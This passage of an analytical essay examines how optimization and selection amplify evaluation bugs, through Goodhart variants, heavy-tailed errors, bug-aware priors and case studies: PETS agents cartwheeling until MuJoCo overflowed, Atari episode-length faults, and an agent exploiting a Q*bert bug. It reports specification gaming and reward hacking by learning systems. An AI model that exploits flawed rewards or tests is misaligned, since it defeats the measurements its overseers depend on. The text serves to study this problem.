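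Without a partial bonus to follow, an adaptive search has no such head start, but it still responds differently once it has found the bug. In the earlier example of expected improvement, the best error so far was 10%, and the search chose a little-explored configuration with an expected improvement of 0.76 points. Suppose a bug now gives one trial a false error of 4%. Against this new best, the expected improvement of the little-explored configuration drops to 0.01 points. A neighbour of the bugged trial, with a predicted error of 5% and an uncertainty of 1.5 points, has an expected improvement of 0.23 points, so the false score draws new trials towards the bug and away from correctly scored configurations.

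Population-based training spreads a bug by copying the models that trigger it. Suppose each round replaces each of the worst four models in a population of 20 with a copy of one of the best four, chosen at random. A single bugged model at the top then gains one copy on average in the first round. If the copies keep triggering the bug, the average number of bugged models grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and, after six rounds, all 20. Each copy also gets slightly altered hyperparameters, so the method tries variations on the bug and keeps those with the largest bonus.

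An adaptive search can also steer away from a bug. Suppose settings near a fault in a simulator usually crash the run and only occasionally produce a huge score. If the harness gives crashed runs the worst possible score, most scores from that region are bad, and Bayesian optimization may stop sampling there before any run produces a huge score. Random search keeps drawing from the region at the same rate. Assuming that nearby configurations score alike can have a similar effect, because a Gaussian process fitted under that assumption may treat one isolated high score as noise.

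This protection is unreliable. *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood* (Martinez-Cantin, McCourt and Tee, 2017) reports that Gaussian processes are very sensitive to outlying scores, which can distort their predictions and bias the search. It replaces the normal noise distribution with Student's t, which allows for occasional very large errors. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) finds that a robust model alone gives suboptimal results, and adds a step that classifies individual scores as outliers. Such a method may exclude an isolated score caused by a bug, but it could equally exclude a real breakthrough. It also has little evidence of a bug that inflates a whole region, because the inflated scores are consistent with each other.

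### Why more seeds make the false score look safer

Shrinkage works well on the error it was designed for. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. With 16 test items, the winners' average lead over the other candidates was 5.0 points too high. Shrinking the leads brought the average within 0.6 points of the held-out result.

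Now take a candidate with a true performance of 0 that triggers a bug worth 5 points on every run. The developer trains it with more seeds, averages the scores and shrinks the average towards 0:

| Seeds | Noise in the average | Fraction of the lead treated as real | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 4.71 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 4.95 |

As the developer added seeds, a candidate that had only been lucky on its first run would fall back towards 0, but the bugged one stays at 5. The formula gives its score more weight with each seed, because it treats agreement between runs as evidence of accuracy. Similarly, in Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation, a version of the standard method that repeatedly resampled the data still estimated large, stable gains where the true gain was zero.

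Estimating the prior from the scores makes the problem slightly worse. If a bug adds 5 points to the score of one candidate out of 16, the expected variance of the scores rises from 1.25 to 2.81. Empirical Bayes counts the increase as real differences between candidates, so the fraction of the variance counted as real rises from 0.80 to about 0.91. The bug therefore weakens the correction for every candidate, including those that were merely lucky.

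### A prior that allows for bugs

The formula goes wrong because its prior contains only honest candidates. In principle, a developer can repair it by adding bugged ones. Keep the same true performances and noise, and suppose that each candidate has a 1% chance of receiving a bonus of exactly 5 points. Honest scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.25, while bugged scores have the same variance around 5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a bug, 1 to 99, by the ratio of the two densities at the observed score v:

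odds that the candidate is bugged = (1/99) · exp(4v − 10)

Let q be the corresponding probability. The expected true performance is 0.8v if the candidate is honest and 0.8(v − 5) if it is bugged, since the bonus has to come off before shrinking. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

expected true performance = 0.8v − 4q

| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Chance of a bug | Bug-aware estimate |
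|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7% | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 36% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 80% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 99.6% | 0.0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | over 99.9% | 0.8 |

Between scores of about 2.9 and 4.4, the estimate falls as the score rises. Above about 4.4 it rises again, because the candidate is almost certainly bugged, and among bugged candidates a higher score suggests a better one. The estimate is still lower at 5 than at 3, so a developer who uses it should prefer a candidate that scores 3 to one that scores 5. Ordinary shrinkage cannot reverse the order of candidates in this way when they all have the same noise.

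Running more seeds now helps to identify bugs. If the score of 4 is an average over four seeds, the chance that a bug produced it rises from 80% to 92%, because luck is a less plausible explanation and very few candidates unaffected by a bug are truly that good.

The estimate depends heavily on two numbers that the developer has to guess. For the same score of 4, different assumptions give very different answers:

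| Assumed frequency | Assumed bonus | Expected true performance at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 8 | 3.1 |

A developer who expects a bonus of 8 concludes that a score of 4 is too low to come from the bug, and trusts the score almost fully. It is safer to treat the bonus as uncertain. If the bonus is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the estimate at a score of 4 is about 1.0, and it stays close to zero at scores of 5 and 6.

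The frequency of bugs is hard to measure. If 100 randomly chosen candidates have no bugs, the true frequency could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out anything above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 inspections. The model is more useful for deciding which candidates to inspect than for producing a corrected score. Under every assumption in the table, a score of 4 is more suspicious than a score of 2, and looking at how the candidate earned it could show whether a bug was responsible.

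### Two forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the causal form, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. In the adversarial form, other people or programs with different aims exploit the measure. The regressional and extremal forms require only selection.

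Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable with any inexact measure, but a higher score still indicates a better candidate on average. Repeating the selection in a loop can still do harm. Hu and Tang consider a loop in which every proposed change is equally harmful and any change that scores better on a fresh test is accepted. True performance drifts downwards, even though every accepted change was measured as a gain.

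In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One version comes from an oversimplified model, like the straight line that Bastani and colleagues fitted to a curve that drops at the end. Another is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that may be accurate in ordinary weather but reads too low above the speeds it was built for. The rare-bug model changes regime at a score of about 3.6. Most candidates below that score have no bug and are scored roughly right, while most above it are bugged and score about 5 points too high.

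*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The bug-aware estimate is also Bayesian, but the developer has to know different things beforehand to use it. The developer can measure the noise by repeating runs, but the scores of ordinary candidates contain no information about a bug that none of them trigger.

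### Errors with no typical size

So far, every bugged candidate has received a similar bonus. Real faults can produce bonuses of very different sizes, and a wider search then finds larger ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In the Pareto distribution, a standard example, this chance is proportional to 1/x^α. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the median of the largest of K Pareto values grows in proportion to K^(1/α). With α = 3 and a smallest possible value of 1, this median rises from 5.2 for 100 candidates to 11.3 for 1,000. The expected maximum of the same numbers of standard normal values rises only from 2.5 to 3.2.

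A high score is also weak evidence of good performance when very large errors are relatively likely. Suppose a candidate scores 100. Its true performance could be 0 with an error of 100, or 1 with an error of 99. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 99 is about e^99.5 times as likely as one of 100, so the score is strong evidence for the better candidate. If the density of the errors is proportional to 1/x⁴, as with α = 3, an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely, so the score hardly helps distinguish a good candidate from an average one.

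In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a developer who keeps raising the minimum score for accepting a candidate. They proved that if the errors are independent of true performance and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true performance of the accepted candidates returns to the average for all candidates. If the errors have a light tail and true performance has no upper limit, the average for accepted candidates rises without limit. Exponential errors give an intermediate result. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that with exponential errors and a true performance between 0 and 1, this average rises at first and then levels off.

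The same paper derives a rough limit on selection when errors follow a power law. If the score has a correlation of 0.99 with true performance, selecting less than about the top 14%, equivalent to picking the best of seven, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 49%. These are approximations for one family of distributions and may not hold for others, but they show that a high correlation over all candidates is little evidence that the score is accurate for the few at the top.

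Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N selection with up to 65,536 candidates. True performance had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so differences in score mainly reflected quality. With normal errors, the winner's true performance kept rising as candidates were added. With heavy-tailed errors from Student's t or lognormal distributions, it rose to a peak and then declined. The peak came at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and much later in the sixth. With Lévy errors, whose tails are so heavy that their variance is infinite, selection never produced a significant gain.

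A higher score can be bad news even when the errors have a light tail. Gui and colleagues proved that, if errors are independent of true performance, a higher score is good news for every possible mix of candidates exactly when the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal distribution meets this condition. The rare-bug model has an equally light tail but violates the condition because its errors have a second peak at 5. This is why the bug-aware estimate dips and then recovers, whereas with a heavy tail it falls back towards the average and stays there.

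*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the winning score in best-of-N selection can grow no faster than a power of log N. The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe failures that are possible when developers train a model directly against the same scores. But this limit on the score doesn't guarantee that the winner is any better than an average candidate.

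### When bad candidates have the largest errors

Most of these theorems assume that errors are independent of true performance, which an evaluation bug may well violate. A weak model might trigger a fault more often than a strong one, for instance because it crashes more. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed dependent errors. If true performance and error are jointly normal with average 0, variances a and b and covariance c, then among candidates that score above a high threshold m

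average true performance ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

With c = 0 this is ordinary shrinkage. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the factor positive. But the factor can be negative if errors vary more than performance and are largest for bad candidates. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores indicate worse candidates even without heavy tails. In another of their examples, errors are heavy-tailed and largest where true performance is lowest, and selection drives true performance to its minimum, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law.

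It can be enough for bad candidates to have more variable scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

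N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If wrong answers score 1 lower on average, they catch up at about 7 candidates when their standard deviation is 0.5 larger, and at about 3,000 when it is 0.25 larger. So a small change in the tail determines whether a search of ordinary size is safe. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues where worse candidates had noisier scores, the winner of a large search was worse than a randomly chosen candidate.

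El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how a single wrong constant in a simulator can have this effect. They scored 100,000 versions of a content recommender in a simulator that underestimated how easily the user becomes addicted. The scores correlated with true performance at 0.8. The top-scoring version got 61,099 in the faulty simulator but only 986 in the correct one, where the best available version got 56,539.

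Evidence on how often real scores have this problem comes mainly from reward models, neural networks trained to predict how good an answer is. Kwa and colleagues examined two, and both seemed to be light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by as much as 17.1 points. Harmful tails were uncommon in these tests, but a search of 32 answers would usually miss a fault that affects one answer in 1,000.

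## Hyperparameter tuning that broke a physics simulator

Researchers often treat a physics simulator's scores as correct because it computes them from equations, rather than learning to score from examples as a reward model does. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used such a simulator to tune the settings of a program that controls simulated robots. On one task, the tuned settings scored about ten times as high as settings chosen by an expert. Some of the best agents were turning cartwheels instead of running, so fast that the simulator's numbers overflowed.

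### Planning with a learned model

The program was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a method of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Model-free methods learn which actions earn rewards without predicting their effects, and they usually need much more practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS and reported that it matched two leading model-free methods on a running task, with 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other.

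PETS practises in episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task:

1. In the first episode, the agent acts at random and records what happens.
2. PETS trains five neural networks on the record. Given the robot's current state and an action, each network outputs a probability distribution for the next state. Each trains on a different random resample of the data, so the networks tend to disagree where data are scarce.
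3. At every step of the next episode, a planner draws several hundred sequences of future actions and uses the networks to predict the reward of each. It keeps the best few, draws new sequences similar to them and repeats.
4. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new state and plans again.
5. PETS adds the new data to the record, retrains the networks and starts another episode.

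With the expert settings, the planner compares 2,500 sequences at each step, or 2.5 million in an episode of 1,000 steps. Choosing the highest predicted reward favours sequences whose reward the networks overestimate. *Specification Gaming Examples*, DeepMind's list of unintended solutions, includes planners whose plans run through the worst-modelled parts of the environment. PETS can correct this kind of error because it tries its plans in the simulator and retrains on the results. But it has no such check on the simulator, so if the simulator computes a motion wrongly, the networks learn the wrong motion and the planner uses it.

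### What HalfCheetah rewards

HalfCheetah is a standard task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in reinforcement learning. The robot is a flat, two-dimensional body with a front and a back leg, and the agent controls six joints. In the standard version, which Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documents, the reward at each step is

reward = (metres moved forward) / 0.05 − 0.1 · (sum of the six squared control signals)

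The control signals lie between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 50 simulated seconds, and continues even if the robot falls over.

Over an episode, the first term totals 20 points for every metre between start and finish. A return (total reward) of 10,000 therefore means the robot covered about 500 metres at an average of 10 metres per second. A return of 50,000 means about 2.5 kilometres at 50 metres per second, or 180 km/h. The formula has no upper limit on speed and no term for posture.

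### Four searches and two groups of settings

Zhang and colleagues divided the hyperparameters into two groups. They tuned one group at a time and kept the other at the expert values from the original PETS work. For HalfCheetah, these were the values and search ranges:

| Group | Hyperparameter | Expert value | Search range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.04 |
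| Model training | Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) | 0.000075 | 0.0000001 to 0.1 |
| Model training | Passes through the data per episode | 5 | 3 to 20 |
| Planner | Rounds of sampling | 5 | 3 to 8 |
| Planner | Sequences per round | 500 | 200 to 700 |
| Planner | Fraction of sequences kept | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.5 |
| Planner | Smoothing between rounds | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Planner | Steps planned ahead | 30 | 5 to 60 |

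The researchers tuned each group with random search, Hyperband, population-based training and the backtracking variant. Random search trained 40 configurations for 300 episodes each, 12,000 in total, and Hyperband used 11,982. Population-based training ran 40 agents and replaced the weakest with copies of better ones every five episodes. Each copy received the original's training data as well as its networks and hyperparameters.

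The selection score was an agent's average return over its three most recent episodes. Averaging reduces the effect of one lucky episode, but not the effect of a trick that works in every episode.

The researchers also considered selecting agents by how accurately their networks predicted the next state, which would not have directly rewarded speed. But that score can favor poor agents. In a separate test with 40 random planning horizons, the five agents with the lowest returns predicted their own recent episodes better than the five with the highest. The poor agents kept falling to the ground, so their networks had learned to predict little else.

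### From running to cartwheels

A HalfCheetah agent normally learns to move right, then walk, and finally run. When the researchers tuned the planner settings, most agents from random search and the backtracking variant ended with returns of around 10,000. A few agents from ordinary population-based training learned to roll in repeated cartwheels and reached much higher speeds.

The largest returns came from tuning the model-training settings, where the top five agents in population-based training averaged around 50,000. Without copying the training data, performance fell by 75% in this setup, compared with 25% when the researchers tuned the planner. An agent that has learned to roll has data on how rolling works, so a copy that inherits the data doesn't have to discover rolling again.

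Some agents ran so fast that the simulator failed with an overflow error, which ended their training. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a curve once a third of the population, about 13 of 40 agents, had failed. Their plot for the model-training settings has four "Simulation Broken" labels, apparently one for each search method.

The tenfold improvement comes from a second stage, in which the researchers used the best settings from each search to train new agents on five seeds. Some of these runs overflowed too. The reported score was the highest average return reached so far, which favours runs with large swings. However, the researchers measured the expert settings in the same way.

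Fresh seeds are a good test for luck, and they revealed a weakness in population-based training. It had done best during the search, but its schedules did worse in the new HalfCheetah runs than the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband. A schedule records only how the hyperparameters changed, so a new agent lacks the networks and data that agents inherited during the search. The tenfold gain persisted with fresh seeds because the new agents used the same simulator and earned the same reward for cartwheels. The crash-prone image classifier kept its false score on new photographs for the same reason.

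Gains on the other tasks were smaller. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the tuned settings earned 1.5 to 2 times the return of the expert settings, and the differences on the remaining three tasks were smaller still.

### A permitted gait and a simulator fault

The cartwheel follows the rules of the task. If the aim is to cover the most ground, rolling is a better solution as long as it really is faster. If the aim is to learn to run, the reward is wrong, and rolling would score higher even in a perfect simulator. A developer could fix this by ending the episode when the body turns over or by rewarding only upright movement.

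The overflow is an error under either aim. According to *Simulation*, part of MuJoCo's documentation, the simulator computes accelerations from the current state, then uses them to advance the state by a small, fixed time step. In the standard HalfCheetah task this step is 0.01 seconds, so a robot moving at 50 metres per second travels half a metre between calculations. A fast-spinning leg could be deep in the ground before the simulator registers the contact, and the force that pushes it out could be very large.

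*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the study, gives an example of the resulting warning of an infinite, undefined or huge acceleration, in this case after 40.42 simulated seconds, about four fifths of the way through an episode. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for users of robot simulators, lists large joint forces, long time steps and severe self-collision as possible causes of the same warning.

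It is less clear how much of the speed before the overflow was already an error. MuJoCo's automatic checks look for invalid or excessively large values, so they could miss a smaller error that adds a little speed with every turn. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a similar case from 2013 in which simulated creatures sank into the floor between time steps and gained free energy from the force that pushed them out. Zhang and colleagues write that a bug in HalfCheetah allows the forward speed to grow to infinity, but they don't identify the speed at which the simulation stops being accurate. Retraining the agents with a shorter physics step could test this. If they became much slower, the lost speed had probably come from numerical error.

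The effect of an overflow on the score also depends on the harness. The current version of MuJoCo resets the simulation when it detects an invalid value, which would return the robot to the start. If the harness continued the episode, it would count this jump as backward movement, and the reward formula would cancel all the points earned for distance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the affected agents stopped instead. Other harnesses have rewarded the overflow directly. In a 1998 aircraft-landing experiment on DeepMind's list, an evolved program produced forces so large that the simulator treated them as zero and gave a perfect score.

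### Why backtracking blocked the cartwheel

The backtracking variant keeps the best agents from all earlier stages of the search. At intervals it compares the current agents with these and replaces any poor ones with better earlier agents. Zhang and colleagues added backtracking to avoid the sudden drops in performance that are common in reinforcement learning.

With this variant, no agent learned to roll when the researchers tuned the planner settings. They explain that the robot has to fall over before it can learn to roll. An agent that starts to stumble earns less reward than one that runs well, so the search replaces it with a good runner before the stumble can develop into a cartwheel. Ordinary population-based training also replaces weak agents, but it compares them only with others at the same stage of training, so a stumbling agent is more likely to be kept.

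The explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it as an interpretation and does not test it separately. Random search has no backtracking, and most of its agents in this group also ended up at around 10,000. The protection appears to have failed for the model-training settings, since one of the four "Simulation Broken" labels there seems to belong to the backtracking variant.

Backtracking does not distinguish between a setback that leads to an exploit and one that leads to a real improvement. The researchers noted that the variant could get stuck on solutions that were good but not the best, and they left it out of their experiments on the other three tasks to save computing time. Similarly, agents that planned only a few steps ahead did well in the first ten episodes but never learned the gaits with higher returns.

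### Untapped performance or exploitation

Zhang and colleagues describe the agent that caused the overflow as "so successful that it 'breaks down' the simulator", and they use the results to argue that automatic tuning can outperform human experts. In the blog post, Lambert and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms have much more potential than researchers had realized, and that the field needs new benchmarks. The best agents were already close to the limit of realistic behaviour in MuJoCo. Researchers also relied on MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left the field's measured progress "vulnerable to being gamed".

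The second conclusion weakens the first. If HalfCheetah scores no longer measure realistic movement, a return of 50,000 is poor evidence that PETS has become much better at controlling robots. It does show that the tuned agents were far better at maximizing the reward as written. Hopper is better evidence that PETS had untapped performance, because the paper reports no exploit there, but the gain was at most twofold.

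Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, later treated the case as a warning. In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploits by physical robots, because physical movement is orders of magnitude slower than electronics, which slows the feedback between an agent and the world. Agents that handle email or bank accounts lack this protection because they act in a digital environment, where feedback is very fast. Lambert returned to the cartwheel in another Interconnects post, *OpenAI's o3*, where he defines over-optimization as what happens when the optimizer is stronger than its environment or reward function. He blames over-optimization in simulated control on brittle environments and unrealistic tasks.

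DeepMind's list defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its entry "Half Cheetah spinning" describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm that exploited a reward for forward velocity and caused an overflow error. The entry doesn't mention the hyperparameter search, which chose the settings and, in population-based training, copied the agents that rolled.

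Whether the cartwheel belongs on the list depends on what the task's designers wanted. DeepMind (2020) places unexpected solutions on a spectrum from AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 to a robot that flips a Lego block over when it should stack it. DeepMind says it has no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The overflow is easier to classify, because no designer wants a simulator to produce invalid numbers.

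### The missing comparison

The study does not show whether a larger search made the problem worse. The main searches all had about the same budget. One further experiment doubled the budget to 80 configurations, but it also changed the search space by tuning both groups of settings together. In that experiment, population-based training did worse on HalfCheetah than random search and Hyperband.

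They also did not repeat the searches on a repaired simulator. A direct test would run searches of 5, 10, 20 and 40 configurations in the original version, then use each winner's settings to train new agents in a version with shorter physics steps and a reward for upright running. If the results, averaged over many repeated searches, declined as the searches grew, as in the rare-bug model, that would mean selection was favouring the faults at the expense of running ability. The results might also improve, because settings that help an agent learn to roll could help it learn to run. The published scores fit either outcome, because the agents were both trained and scored in the faulty simulator.

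## Atari scores and the length of an episode

Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent can raise its return only by covering more ground. In many other tasks, an episode ends when a particular event occurs, such as the player losing its last life, so an agent can also score more by making the episode longer.

Suppose an agent earns r points per step, and each step has a chance q of ending the episode. The expected number of steps E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − q) · E, because the first step always takes place and the episode then continues with probability 1 − q. Solving this gives E = 1/q, so

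expected return = r / q

With r = 1, cutting q from 1% to 0.01% raises the expected return from 100 to 10,000. An agent may lower q by dodging enemies better, which is a real gain in skill. It may also hide in a corner, or trigger a fault that stops the game from ending, and earn exactly the same return. A limit of T steps changes the formula to

expected return = r · (1 − (1 − q)^T) / q

Three invented agents show the effect of a limit on the choice:

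| Agent | Points per step | Chance of ending per step | Return without a limit | Return with 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Better player | 2 | 1% | 200 | 200 |
| Staller | 0.1 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 |

The outer loop picks the staller when episodes have no length limit, even though the staller earns points at a tenth of the ordinary player's rate and comes last with the limit in place.

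Dividing by q also gives the scores a heavy tail. Suppose all candidates earn points at the same rate, 1 per step, and q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1%. The chance of an expected return above x is then 100/x, which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The median of the highest expected return is about 1,500 among 10 candidates and about 14,500 among 100.

### Scores under three time limits

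The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs more than 60 Atari 2600 games in an emulator, and researchers use it to compare reinforcement-learning algorithms. The agent receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action and gets the game's points as its reward. Five minutes of play is 18,000 frames, and agents usually choose a new action every fourth frame.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) pointed out that published scores used different time limits. An earlier set of recommendations for the benchmark used 5 minutes, while most recent algorithms used 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after 5.

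They measured the effect on two algorithms, Rainbow and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. On their scale, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the human world record:

| Algorithm | Time limit | Median game | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
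| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow-IQN scores highest under every time limit, so in this comparison the limit changes the scores without changing which algorithm is chosen. But a developer who compared Rainbow with no limit to Rainbow-IQN with a 30-minute limit would wrongly rank Rainbow higher.

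The mean rises much more than the median because a few agents were still gaining points after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these endless scores as 200% of the record, which adds about 3.4 points to the mean over 58 games. Rainbow-IQN played endlessly in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, which contribute about 10 of its 30.89 points. Rainbow failed at Asteroids with all five seeds, and that game accounts for more than half of the gap between the two agents' means without a time limit.

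### An Atlantis score that needed more than 30 minutes

The highest published score on Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues call this score "almost certainly wrong" because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes. The paper on C51, one of Rainbow's components, contained the same mistake and later received an erratum.

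A likely explanation comes from *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. OpenAI's Baselines, the original implementation, inherited a default that allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while two of the other libraries stopped at exactly 108,000. Baselines averaged 2,088,141 on Atlantis over five training runs. When the researchers set its limit to 108,000 frames, the average fell to 848,218, close to the other two libraries' averages of 881,192 and 946,388. The paper does not discuss the earlier score of 2,311,815, but the same default probably produced it. At the rate the agents limited to 108,000 frames scored, reaching that total would take about 80 minutes of play.

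The longer limit could also lower an agent's score. Cutting the limit to 108,000 frames raised the Baselines average from −14.2 to −3.9 in Tennis and from −13.4 to −3.0 in Double Dunk, probably because an agent that loses more points than it wins falls further behind in a longer game. Using the same limit for all three libraries removed the statistically significant differences between them in these two games and Atlantis. The libraries still differed in six other games, so the time limit was not the only inconsistency.

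The researchers found the differing default by running several implementations of one algorithm on the same games and reading the code wherever the results didn't match.

### The case against time limits

Toromanoff and colleagues nevertheless want no time limit in training or testing. They object mainly that a limit makes strong agents indistinguishable. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, three leading algorithms had almost the same published scores because all of them survived the full 30 minutes. An outer loop that compares such candidates chooses mostly by luck. Limits also rule out a fair comparison with people, whose records took hours of play. At the rate the time-limited PPO agents scored, matching the Atlantis record of 10,604,840 would take more than six hours.

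ALE's creators included the limit on episode length because a few games might otherwise never finish. In Tennis, random play loses far more points than it wins, so an agent can learn never to serve, which keeps the score at zero and the game from ending. Toromanoff and colleagues reply that agents learn to do nothing in such games even with a limit, and that the limit spoils the evaluation of all the other games.

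When the researchers removed the limit on episode length, they ran into a bug in the emulator. BattleZone regularly reached a state in which more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. Yars' Revenge sometimes did the same. A single occurrence could ruin a training run, because the agent stayed stuck in an episode that never finished. The researchers found these faults by chance and expect that other games have them too.

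Their remedy is to end an episode after 5 minutes without reward, or after 100 hours in any case. This stops a frozen game quickly but lets an agent that keeps scoring play on. The rule is part of SABER, their standard for Atari experiments, which also fixes the available actions. To prevent an agent from succeeding by memorizing a sequence of moves, SABER makes the emulator repeat the previous action 25% of the time.

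The remedy does not stop an agent that keeps scoring slowly. An agent that earns one reward every 5 minutes, or about 1,200 in total, can play until the 100-hour limit. Toromanoff and colleagues describe a similar agent in Bank Heist, which learned that a bonus reappears when the player changes level and collected it repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in four other games. Running such agents also takes a lot of computation, because 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the 200 million on which the researchers trained each agent.

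Counting an endless score as 200% of the record can bring back the problem that time limits caused. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) applies the 200% ceiling to later agents. The record on Time Pilot is 65,300. One agent scored 216,770 and another 450,810, but both count as 200%.

Another emulator fault lowers the scores of the best agents. When the score in Asterix reaches 1 million, the emulator sends a reward of minus 1 million and the total resets to zero. An agent that earns 1.1 million points therefore gets a score of 100,000 and ranks below one that earns 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They suggest watching for very large negative rewards, since no genuine reward in the 61 games they tested is below −1,000.

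### The Q*bert bug

The best-documented Atari exploit came from a training method that itself works by selection. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. The method adds random noise to a neural network's parameters to make 798 variants, plays one episode with each and ranks them by score. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50 and repeats. The weights depend only on rank, so the top variant gets about 8% of the total however large its lead.

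In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The researchers trained three agents with their method and three with a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI, then replayed each finished agent 30 times from slightly different starting conditions. These are the average scores:

| Training run | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
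| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |
| Mean of the three | 95,017 | 7,383 |

The best agent had found a bug in the game. It completes the first level and then jumps between platforms in what looks like a random pattern. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game then fails to move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the agent rapidly gains points. The researchers limited each episode to 25,000 steps, about 28 minutes, which kept the total to nearly 1 million points.

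The exploit often failed, and 22 of the 30 replays scored low. The paper does not list those scores, but the mean and standard deviation (433,050) are consistent with eight replays scoring nearly 1 million and 22 scoring a few thousand. On that estimate, the ranking of the three agents depends on the statistic used. The exploiting agent ranks first by mean and by best replay, but the middle agent ranks first by median because its scores barely vary around 16,673.

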